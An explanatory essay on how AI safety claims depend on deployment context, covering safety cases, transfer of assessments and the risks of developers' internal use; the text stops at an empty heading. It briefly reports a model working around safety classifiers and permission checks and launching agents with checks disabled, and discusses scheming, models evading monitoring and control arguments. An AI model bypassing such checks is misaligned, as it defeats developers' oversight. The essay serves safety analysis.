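# Deployment context and AI safety claims

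## What does it mean to say that an AI system is safe in a given setting?

Calling an AI system safe in a given setting means claiming that the risk from using it there, with those users, tools and protections, stays below a stated level. AI companies make such claims when they decide whether to release a system, and customers, regulators and outside testers then rely on them. The claims rest on assumptions about how the system will be used, which change as more people get access. For example, a company may first let its own engineers work with a new model, then sell access to banks and hospitals, then open it to the public. How much the company's findings at one stage reveal about the next can vary widely.

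Anthropic sells one trained network under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Its *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, describes them as configurations of a single model with identical weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the network does. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, because extra safeguards block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. Version 5.2 works the same way. According to Anthropic's November 9 launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the safeguards on Fable allow the company to offer it to all users. A claim that the model is safe for the public therefore has to specify which configuration the public will use.

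New safeguards can also change a release decision quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient and limiting access to a handful of organisations.

### The model and the system

The model is the trained network, without the software, filters and people around it. The system is the model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and monitoring, as people use it. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, calls the model the "core engine" and describes the system as the complete product around it.

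*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses the parts of a typical chatbot to distinguish the model from the rest of the system. It counts a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters, and it also includes the architecture, without which the parameters compute nothing. The model therefore includes the weights and any adapter, a small set of extra trained weights that a developer attaches to an existing network. It excludes the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that come before every conversation, and any database that the system searches for answers. Filters are harder to place because some, such as lists of banned words, have no trained parameters, while classifiers, which are separate and smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests or answers, have many. For questions of safety, it is simplest to treat a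 classifier as part of the surrounding system, since a provider can switch it on for one customer and off for another without changing the main network.

Everyday usage is looser than this. As Sun and colleagues point out, Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filtering in the product as well as the model. Usage can be inconsistent even within a single document. In one passage of its September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having more permissive safeguards, and in another as having none.

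Test scores hide the same ambiguity. A bare network cannot sit a test; somebody has to give it a prompt, and often tools and several attempts. *AI as systems not just models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts this in a formula. If *S(m)* is the set of all systems that anyone could build on model *m*, and *φ(s)* is the score of system *s*, then the score that a developer reports for the model is roughly

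$$\phi_{\text{reported}}(m) \approx \max_{s \in S(m)} \phi(s)$$

that is, the score of the best system built on it. Safety researchers run a similar search when they look for the arrangement that brings out a model's worst behaviour. A customer's own system may fall well short of the published number. It may also exceed it, because testers try only some of the possible systems and a later user may find better tools.

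### Five features of a setting

A setting, or deployment context, is one way of using a model, defined by the model version, access and tools, safeguards, monitoring and users.

A safety claim needs to specify the model version because one name can cover several networks. Developers save snapshots during training, and some keep a helpful-only version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic ran the evaluations in its September card on final snapshots unless it noted otherwise, but it gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. A test on a helpful-only version can show what the network is able to do, but not how often the released version would refuse.

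A deployment setting includes both how people access the model and what the model can reach through its tools. Singapore AISI gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that gets its facts wrong. The chatbot may invent a refund policy, and if it can also take actions, it may process the wrong refund.

Safeguards can be inside the model, as trained refusals, or around it, as classifiers and account bans. A few lines of text in the system prompt can also affect safety. When Anthropic tested its September model on claude.ai, its public chat site, the safety instructions in the site's system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. A business that uses the same model through an API (a connection for other software) and writes its own system prompt cannot assume the same improvement.

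Monitoring depends on what data the provider keeps and for how long. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Each request may look unremarkable alone, so a provider that deletes everything immediately can't detect the pattern.

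The setting also includes the users and what the provider knows about them. A bank's security team and someone who wants to rob the bank may send identically worded requests for code that exploits a software flaw.

Most use of the leading models falls into three settings. Internal use is use by the developer's own staff and automated agents, before or instead of release. Enterprise use is use by organisations under contract. Anonymous public access is use by people whose identity and purpose the provider has not verified. Practice varies between companies, but typical values in late 2026 look like this:

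| Feature | Internal use | Enterprise use | Anonymous public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and training | Final version, earlier snapshots, sometimes a helpful-only version | Released version, sometimes with the customer's own fine-tuning | Released version |
| Access and tools | The developer's own code, data and computers | The customer's code, data and services, through an API or cloud provider | A chat site or app, or an API, plus whatever the user connects |
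| Safeguards | Permission rules and human approval; misuse filters may be looser | The provider's classifiers plus the customer's own controls | Trained refusals and the provider's full set of classifiers |
| Monitoring and data retention | The developer can log all activity | Depends on the contract: the provider, the customer or nobody may hold the records | The provider keeps conversations for a time and scans them automatically |
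| Users and what is known of them | Employees with known names and jobs | A known organisation; often unknown individuals within it | An email address or payment card; purpose unknown |

Vetted access lies between enterprise use and anonymous public access, although its safeguards are looser than those for the general public or an ordinary business. The provider checks a user's identity and purpose and then lifts some safeguards, as Anthropic does for Mythos through its verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity. Product design makes these settings even harder to separate. Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. Those customers benefit from the less restricted configuration, but only for scanning and patching code.

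The table's columns, read from left to right, do not form a scale from safe to dangerous. Until June 9, 2026, Anthropic kept conversations from its consumer plans but none from organisations with a zero-retention agreement, so it could review past use by the public but not by those organisations. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days on every platform for the models it lists. Eligible businesses have a temporary exemption for the Fable models, though real-time classifiers still check their traffic. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a planned successor to that exemption that would let a business keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Alerts would go to the business's own staff for review. The claim "somebody monitors this system" could be true under all of these arrangements, but they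 differ in who does the monitoring and how much past use that person can see.

### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim is a statement that a system's risk is below some level in a stated setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim in general as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "Claude is safe" doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't specify which system it refers to or how much risk counts as safe.

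*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a more precise safety claim. It concerns a hypothetical system that anyone with a free online account can reach through an API, while an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The risk is unacceptable if the system has a one in ten million or greater chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The numbers are only illustrative, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure such a small probability directly, but a reader can still tell what the developer would be promising and for which deployment.

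The argument behind such a claim is called a safety case. Buhl and colleagues define it as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough "in a given operational context". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly defines it as a structured argument that a system is "safe within a particular training or deployment context". The argument holds only within its stated scope, which for Buhl and colleagues includes who can access the model and how. They presume the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases, though critics in those fields object that a poor one can create false assurance.

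Buhl and colleagues argue that the scope of a safety case has to cover more than the system on the day of release. They want developers to state which later changes, such as wider access or further fine-tuning, the case already allows for and which would require a new one. Developers would also state any time limits and assumptions, such as the assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts that make safeguards fail). Their sketch of a safety case allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software. Once progress has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

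Safety cases can leave the setting unclear. Google DeepMind wrote one to show that its models were unable to scheme, or pursue hidden aims against their developer's wishes. An external review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), found that DeepMind had limited the case to "internal deployment" without making clear whether the "AI model" was the language model alone or also included its tools, memory and guardrails. DeepMind did not fully explain which teams would use the model, for what purposes, or under what oversight. The reviewers even had to infer that employees would use it. These gaps make it very hard for outsiders to check whether the argument holds in the original setting, and harder still to check whether it holds in another.

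### One coding assistant in three settings

Suppose a developer builds a coding assistant that can read and edit a codebase and run commands, and that its weights do not change.

The developer's engineers use the assistant for three months, and nobody finds a case in which it helped anyone break into an outside computer. This is not very surprising, because the engineers would be risking their jobs and their employer can log every command. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs its own coding agent, Codex, says a security team needs to govern what agents can access, when a person must approve an action, which systems agents can interact with, and what records exist to explain their behaviour. Under such controls, "the assistant does not contribute to break-ins" may well be true of internal use.

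Next, a bank buys the assistant. The bank's programmers are presumably no more likely to misuse it than the developer's were, but the person using it may not be one of them. Anthropic reports that some attempted misuse of AI models has involved stolen credentials of enterprise customers. The assistant also reads material from outside the bank, such as bug reports, in which an attacker can plant instructions. The statement might still be true of the bank, but the three-month trial doesn't establish it.

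Then the developer opens the assistant to the public. Some of the new users want to break into computers, and they can keep rewording a refused request until something stops them. The statement is now probably false, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Refusals, classifiers and account bans now have to keep the risk down, and the engineers in the trial had no reason to attack them.

A safety claim can also be true of an assistant in public use but false of the same assistant inside the company that develops it. For example, "The assistant cannot tamper with the code that trains the next model" is true for a member of the public, whose copy has no access to that code. It is false inside the company if the engineers use the assistant to write that code.

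A rate of unsafe behavior measured in one setting may not hold in another. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launching further AI agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A rate just under 0.01% would still mean nearly a hundred cases per million completions, so the figure is only partly reassuring even for Anthropic's own use. The rate also depends on Anthropic's staff, tasks and tools. A company whose permission checks break more often could see a higher rate from the same model.

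Anyone who cites the three-month trial as evidence that the bank or the public can use the assistant safely is relying on transfer, which means using an assessment from one setting to support a safety claim about another. Developers have to rely on transfer because they must decide whether to release a system before the public has used it. Researchers disagree about how far safety is a property of the model, and so how far it carries over to new settings. To decide whether an assessment transfers, we need to know which of its assumptions still hold in the new setting and what evidence would show that the broken ones don't matter.

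## Which safety claims still hold when the setting changes?

When a system moves to a new setting, the model is often the only part that stays the same. The more of the system's safety comes from the model, the more of a safety assessment should carry over. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that much of a system's safety comes from its model. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask a meaningful safety question about a model without specifying a context.

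### The dispute over model properties

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to click a link. The text looks like ordinary office mail, because the malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the attacker never has to show to the model. A developer who wanted to stop a model from writing phishing emails would therefore have to stop it from writing emails. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about biology, where most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general. Similarly, someone producing disinformation can request accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards.

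An attacker can do all this without a jailbreak, because the model can help while behaving exactly as its developer trained it to. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. An analyst reviewing an account can look at hundreds of requests together, while the model has to respond to each one as it comes.

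But how much context a model lacks depends on the setting. An agent that builds the fake login page, sends the emails and collects the passwords has the whole scheme in its working memory. An attacker can get around this by splitting the job between several sessions or models, so the argument still holds, but the attacker has to do more of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor say their claim mainly concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads). They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so refusing to produce them is right in every context.

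Narayanan and Kapoor's biology example is weaker now than in 2024, when they could point out that information on creating pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard parts were in the laboratory. By June 2026 Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make known biological or chemical weapons, though it said it could not be fully confident either way. In a 16-hour exercise on protecting rice from an engineered fungus, in which every team used the model, two of the three teams built around general microbiologists outperformed all three teams that had plant disease specialists. These abilities make misjudging a request more dangerous, but they don't give the model any more information about who is asking. Anthropic responded by planning to give vetted users access to them, which puts the judgement about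 the person outside the model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend.

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes the newsletter Jural Networks, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This conflicts less with Narayanan and Kapoor's essay than the titles suggest, because they ask where a safety question can be settled, while he asks where to intervene. A developer might reasonably train a model to refuse some requests while accepting that the refusals don't show the product is safe.

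Whether a safety claim holds in a new setting depends on which facts about the model stay true wherever it runs. A network that cannot write a working exploit cannot write one for any user. A trained refusal is part of the weights and goes wherever they go, at least until somebody with fine-tuning access removes it. A filter on the developer's servers does not cover copies of the model that run elsewhere. None of these facts is a safety claim by itself, but an inability like the first can support safety claims in many settings.

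### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have dealt with changes of setting for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for the traditional practice of assessing a product in the setting where people will use it. "Upstream" safety is the newer work on general-purpose models before anyone has decided what they will be used for, such as testing whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

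A humanoid robot is one example of a downstream problem. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer who certified the robot for the factory would therefore learn little about its safety in a care home.

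The deployment context of a self-driving car is formally called its operational design domain. It consists of the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive, including road layout, speed limits and weather. McDermid and colleagues describe what it would take to extend a car's assessment from France to Germany. Engineers list the differences between the two settings and ask whether each could contribute to a hazard. For example, they check whether the two countries have different road signs, whether the signs they share mean the same thing, and whether those signs are the same size, so that the car detects them from the same distance.

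That method works for AI systems too, but the analogy with cars has two limits. A car maker can specify the roads a car is designed for, while the provider of a public chatbot cannot list everything people will do with it. Attackers also keep trying new inputs to make a public AI system fail, whereas people rarely alter roads to make cars crash.

Car makers sometimes analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The automotive standard ISO 26262 calls this a safety element out of context, and testing a general-purpose model before release is a similar exercise. McDermid and colleagues report that this kind of analysis is difficult even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors at the rear only, and covering all the possibilities was more complex than analysing one design. A language model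 has far more possible uses than a motor. Pre-release test results are also hard to interpret on their own. Jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent look terrible to engineers who work to failure targets of one in a million or lower, but whether they are acceptable depends on what the system is for.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that safety cases for advanced AI rely too heavily on developers finding nothing wrong at the point of deployment. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions its makers took throughout development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the argument for its safety. If engineers know why a system is safe, they can check whether that reason still applies in a new setting, but they can't work out what to check from a clean test record alone.

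### Claims that a model lacks an ability

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The robber may be a baby who can't walk yet (inability), in jail (control), or strongly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). Or the manager of a security firm, whose word everyone accepts, may report that the diamond is safe (deference). Only the inability argument holds wherever the robber is put, and it holds only until he learns to walk.

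An inability argument is the claim that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if its developer published the weights and removed every restriction. To support it, testers work out how someone might cause the harm and design safer "proxy tasks" that stand in for the dangerous steps, such as answering questions relevant to bioweapons. If the model fails these tasks even after they fine-tune it on human demonstrations, they infer that it would also fail at the dangerous steps.

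The inference holds only if the testers got at least as much out of the model as later users will. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a score of $T$. Let $\phi_{\text{test}}$ be the best score that the testers obtained and $\phi_{\text{new}}$ the best score that anyone could obtain in the new setting. The claim survives the move if

$$\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{test}} < T - \phi_{\text{test}}$$

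The right-hand side is the margin of safety, and the left-hand side is what the new setting adds through better prompting, more tools, more time or further training. If the testers allowed at least as much of all four and searched well, the left-hand side should be zero or less, so any positive margin is enough. Otherwise, someone has to estimate how much the new setting adds, which can be a lot. In Anthropic's tests of whether a model could evade monitoring, Mythos 5 at first did worse than the earlier Mythos Preview. After researchers optimised its prompts or fine-tuned it on successful attempts, it came close to the score Mythos Preview had reached without such help.

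Claims that a model can't do something transfer well only from settings where users have more resources to settings where they have fewer. If a helpful-only version fails at a task despite having tools, fine-tuning and plenty of time, that supports a claim about a chat site whose users have none of those. Failure on the chat site is weak evidence of what a company with fine-tuning access could achieve, and weaker still for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify for years. Clymer and colleagues point out that later users may also find better scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work), so they want developers either to show a large margin or to keep the power to withdraw the model.

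Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming has "inability" in its title, but it isn't an inability argument, because it depends partly on oversight inside the company. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tries to reuse the case for RobotCorp, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write its product code. RobotCorp doesn't have Google DeepMind's oversight, so it could not simply adopt the conclusion, whereas a case based only on the model's inability to scheme would have transferred. It also says that customers would benefit from safety cases written for reuse as components, but that the developers of the most advanced models don't currently provide them.

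Pure inability claims are also becoming harder to make. Anthropic used to treat failure on a set of automated research tasks as evidence that a model could not greatly speed up AI research. Mythos 5 beat the threshold for top human performance on all but one of the tasks, and Anthropic no longer relies on the set as evidence of safety. METR, an independent evaluation group, ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on its abilities, though it still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. McDermid and colleagues doubt that inability arguments can be very strong in any case, since nobody fully understands what goes on inside a network with billions of weights.

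### Claims that safeguards will hold

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that something stops people from using that ability. Clymer and colleagues classify this as a control argument, along with arguments that human oversight will contain a model that may itself be untrustworthy. The arguments about oversight hold in a new setting only if the oversight there is equally good.

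A claim that relies on safeguards holds in a new setting only if the same safeguards are in place there. Often they aren't, because providers adjust them by customer. Anthropic, for example, lifts some of Claude Opus 5's cybersecurity blocks for verified defenders, and businesses can apply for permission to do penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). A test run with the blocking classifiers on doesn't show how the model behaves for those users. Clymer and colleagues also list secure weights as a precondition for such claims, since anyone who steals the weights can run the model without classifiers.

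The claim also requires that attackers be no stronger in the new setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) separates the two conditions. Its safeguard evaluation measures how long a user would have to spend looking for holes, and the developer then asks whether that much effort would deter people. Suppose testers need 40 hours to get past a set of filters. If the filters stay the same and nobody finds a shortcut, 40 hours is a reasonable estimate in the next setting too. But the share of attackers willing to spend 40 hours may be very different. A curious student gives up after an evening, while a gang that expects to steal millions keeps going, so the safety claim may fail even if the 40-hour estimate still holds.

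### Claims about how a model behaves

A trustworthiness argument is that a model won't cause harm even though it could. The evidence is usually that the model behaved well in a wide range of tests. This evidence carries over to a new setting only if the inputs and stakes there resemble those in the tests.

Clymer and colleagues describe several ways a test can fail to resemble deployment. Testers may spend less effort on jailbreaks than the public will. A test may last an hour, while a deployment may last months, which is long enough for a model's behaviour to drift. A model that aims to please its evaluators may do well while people can check its answers but badly once they can't. The most worrying possibility is a model that behaves well until it has a real chance of getting away with something, because more tests without such a chance would not reveal the problem.

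Scale matters even when the deployment inputs match the test inputs. Suppose testers run 10,000 typical prompts and see no serious failures. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a public service that handles a billion requests would produce about 300,000 serious failures, while a small business that sends a thousand would most likely see none.

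Anthropic had to extend its safety claims to a new setting when it opened Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. Other AI developers and major governments could now use the model, so Anthropic considered whether it might undermine their research or decisions. It concluded from what it called "a few very lightweight assessments" that the model's tendencies probably would not change in important ways. It also acknowledged that it can monitor other organisations much less well than its own staff, and that it can see little of how governments use the model, which makes realistic testing harder. The conclusion may well be right, since there is no obvious reason why a model that works honestly for one research team would sabotage another. But the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence about the model's behaviour inside Anthropic, where the company had watched it work.

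One remedy is to widen access in stages. If isolated failures become more common as the setting changes, the developer can notice before they are frequent enough to do great damage. Clymer and colleagues warn that this works poorly for failures that happen together, such as many copies of a model misbehaving at once, because those may come without a gradual increase.

In deference, their fourth kind of argument, people accept an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. That judgement would carry over to a new setting only if the adviser had good information about the setting and had proved reliable on similar questions. McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of deference because an adviser trained on the same data as the model it is judging may share that model's blind spots.

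### Comparative claims

Developers often claim that a release adds little to the risk that already exists. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how to calculate this. The developer first estimates the existing risk from how long the harmful project would take without the new assistant and how many people would be willing to put in that time. It then estimates the risk with the assistant but no safeguards, and reduces that figure according to how well the safeguards did in testing. The uplift in risk is the difference:

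$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with assistant and safeguards}} - R_{\text{existing}}$$

The subtraction makes the claim depend on a baseline as well as on the system. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such comparisons and report that the baseline matters a great deal. Under a framework they developed with others, openly released models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but substantial risk in creating intimate images of people without their consent.

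The baseline can differ between groups of users. In one of its trials on chemical weapons, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. The result is relevant to people who would otherwise use a search engine. Someone who already has another strong model would presumably gain less, and someone without a chemistry degree or a colleague to help might gain more or nothing.

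Baselines also change over time, usually in a way that makes a new release look better. Once one company has released a capable model, its competitors can say that theirs add little risk. Each of these claims may be true when it is made, even as the total risk keeps rising. A comparative claim therefore needs a date and a named alternative, and it does not establish whether the existing risk was acceptable.

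### Inherited bounds

Anthropic regularly compares a new model with an older one whose risk it has already assessed and found acceptable. If the new model is no more capable and no worse behaved, it should pose no more risk than the old one.

This reasoning suits Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5, its most capable public model, and that its alignment looked no more concerning. Both models were open to the general public, so the comparison was not between very different groups of users. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 did not raise the risk from misaligned behaviour above the level it had already described. It applied the same reasoning to biology and chemistry. Because Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, Anthropic ran only automated tests and skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants.

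The argument is weakest in its claim that Opus 5 is "no more capable" than Mythos 5, which has to be true of each dangerous ability, not just of the average. Opus 5 did as well as Mythos 5 or better on several of the automated biology tests. It scored 0.59 to Mythos 5's 0.56 on a test of virology questions with images, and it matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble. On Anthropic's general index of capability, the two were statistically indistinguishable, at 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161.3 for Mythos 5.

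Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the more dangerous model in biology. Its most concrete evidence was a small experiment that gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt, after giving up on telling the two proteins apart, and none in the other, where it got stuck checking its own work. The difference is striking, and short tests miss long, open-ended tasks like this one. But it comes from only three runs, and the Opus 5 runs used an early snapshot of the model. An inherited bound that depends on such a close comparison is much weaker than one between models that are far apart.

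A bound on how dangerous a model is also doesn't cover changes to the rest of the system, such as its safeguards. Opus 5 has the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that every Opus 5 user can search source code for vulnerabilities. In biology, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as the older Opus 4.8, although it had released Fable 5 with further classifiers on advanced biological research. The claim that Opus 5 is no more dangerous than Mythos 5 can't justify giving it lighter protection than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic needed the separate conclusion that Opus 5 falls below the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons to justify the lighter protection in biology.

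Anthropic could not use the argument for Mythos 5 on the question of automated AI research. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could inherit a bound from Mythos Preview because it was more capable than either. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, so Anthropic had to assess the threshold directly. It relied mainly on its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers, and on internal measures showing no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. Even if the model had been no stronger than its predecessor, the change of setting would have been a problem. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and an assessment for those organisations would not have covered what Fable 5 might do inside other AI companies and governments.

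To assess the risk of misaligned behaviour, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview. It found the new model's capabilities comparable "though slightly stronger" and concluded that the overall risk was not significantly higher. This argument is looser than an inherited bound, and it gets weaker with repetition. If each of ten successive models were 5% riskier than the last, each increase might be judged insignificant, but the tenth model would be 63% riskier than the originally assessed model.

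### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the setting can matter when the model doesn't change. Let $N$ be the number of requests a month, $p$ the share that are malicious, $c$ the share of malicious requests that the model complies with, and $m$ the share of those that the surrounding safeguards miss. Then

$$\text{expected harmful successes} = N \times p \times c \times m$$

All the numbers below are invented. A developer first offers a model without classifiers to vetted users. It then considers opening the same configuration to the public, and later adding classifiers that miss 1% of harmful exchanges.

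| Invented case | Requests a month | Malicious share | Compliance rate | Missed by safeguards | Harmful successes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users, no classifiers | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Public, no classifiers | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Public, with classifiers | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 1% | 10 |

With vetted users, the developer should expect about one harmful success every ten months. Opening the same configuration to the public multiplies that frequency by 10,000, with a factor of 1,000 from the extra requests and a factor of 10 from the less trustworthy users. The compliance rate, the only number in the table that describes the model, stays the same.

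The classifiers reduce the public figure a hundredfold, from 1,000 a month to 10, but that is still a hundred times the vetted figure of 0.1. To match the vetted figure, they would have to miss only one harmful exchange in 10,000. Per request, however, the public service with classifiers is ten times safer than the vetted one, with one success per 100 million requests instead of one per 10 million. Because the public service is safer per request but does more harm in total, a safety claim has to specify which measure it uses.

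The formula treats all harmful successes alike, even though a usable design for a pathogen is more dangerous than a convincing scam email. A developer would need to calculate each kind of harm separately, subtract what attackers could have done anyway, and account for the steps between a harmful answer and actual harm, such as finding a laboratory.

Multiplying the four numbers also assumes that they don't affect one another. A cleverly disguised request may get past both the model's training and the classifier, in which case the classifier misses more than 1% of the requests that get past the training. Attackers who fail can rephrase and try again, and the malicious share may itself rise as more people learn that a system is useful for crime. The vetted figure is probably misleading too, because malicious requests are unlikely to arrive at a steady one a month. It is more likely that none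 arrive for years, and then somebody steals an account and sends several hundred in a weekend.

The malicious share is also the hardest number to estimate before a release, because the new users haven't arrived, and a tenfold error in it causes a tenfold error in the answer. Data from earlier releases would help, but in 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers disclosed too little for outsiders to tell how well monitoring and detection were working.

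## What changes when the developer uses the model itself?

Internal use should carry the least risk from malicious requests, because the developer knows its employees and can monitor them, so the malicious share should be close to zero. But a model can also do damage while carrying out an honest engineer's request, and how much damage depends on what it can reach. Inside the company, that can include the code for the next model, the computers that train it, and the weights themselves.

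In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) argue that the risks of internal use differ from those of released systems and are sometimes greater. They define internal use as staff working with an unreleased model, or running a released model with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. A company can therefore sell a model to the public while its own staff use a riskier version.

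### Newer models with fewer restrictions

A developer's staff usually get its most capable model first. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its announcement on April 7. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launching it. The delay seems to have shortened since then, but Delaney and colleagues think it could grow again, because a company whose model speeds up AI research has a reason not to sell it to competitors.

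Outsiders learn less from an assessment of a public model when the developer is already using a better one internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. By then, Anthropic had an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Within about five weeks of Fable 5's release, an assessment of Anthropic's best public model no longer described the best model the company was using.

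Staff may also work with helpful-only versions, often for safety research. Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial on virology protocols, which compared people who had it with people who had Opus 4.6 and people who had no AI model. It also used helpful-only versions to test for influence operations. But such tests require the company to keep a copy that will help with nearly anything, and an employee with access to that copy does not have to get past refusals.

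Outsiders see little of how developers use their own models, because a model that is never released doesn't go through the outside testing and public scrutiny that come with a launch. There are some exceptions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), warned in October that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

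### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues divide the danger into two threats. A model may do something harmful on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor may misuse, steal or tamper with it. Either could lead to sabotage of the company's research, to catastrophic misuse such as work on a bioweapon, or to an unauthorised copy of the weights outside the developer's safeguards.

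For each threat, they ask about means, motive and opportunity. A model acting alone has the means if it is good enough at hacking or AI research, and at hiding its actions. To look for a motive, testers can set up "honeypots", situations in which the model could misbehave and apparently get away with it. They can also search the logs for cases where it did misbehave. Its opportunity depends on its permissions and on who is watching.

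A malicious employee's means are any capabilities the internal model has beyond those of public models. The company can look for motive by vetting employees and reviewing past security violations. Opportunity depends on how many people have access to the model and whether anyone checks how they use it.

Deliberate harm requires all three, which gives a simple upper limit on its probability:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \min\{P(\text{means}),\ P(\text{motive}),\ P(\text{opportunity})\}$$

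Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a developer that can show that any one of them is very unlikely has bounded the risk, even if it knows little about the other two. Moving from public to internal use affects all three. A newer or helpful-only model increases the means. Access to code and training systems increases the opportunity, although close monitoring can reduce it. Employees are less likely than anonymous users to have a bad motive, but an unfinished model may be more likely to have one than the released version.

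The limit applies only to deliberate harm. Delaney and colleagues leave out ordinary mistakes, such as faulty code from a model whose task is too hard for it. They also recommend that companies send their reports on insider threats to regulators confidentially, because a public list of defences would help a dishonest employee. That makes sense, but the public could then check only the half of the argument that concerns the model. Laws in California and New York already require developers to say how they manage the risks of internal use.

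### The Hugging Face incident

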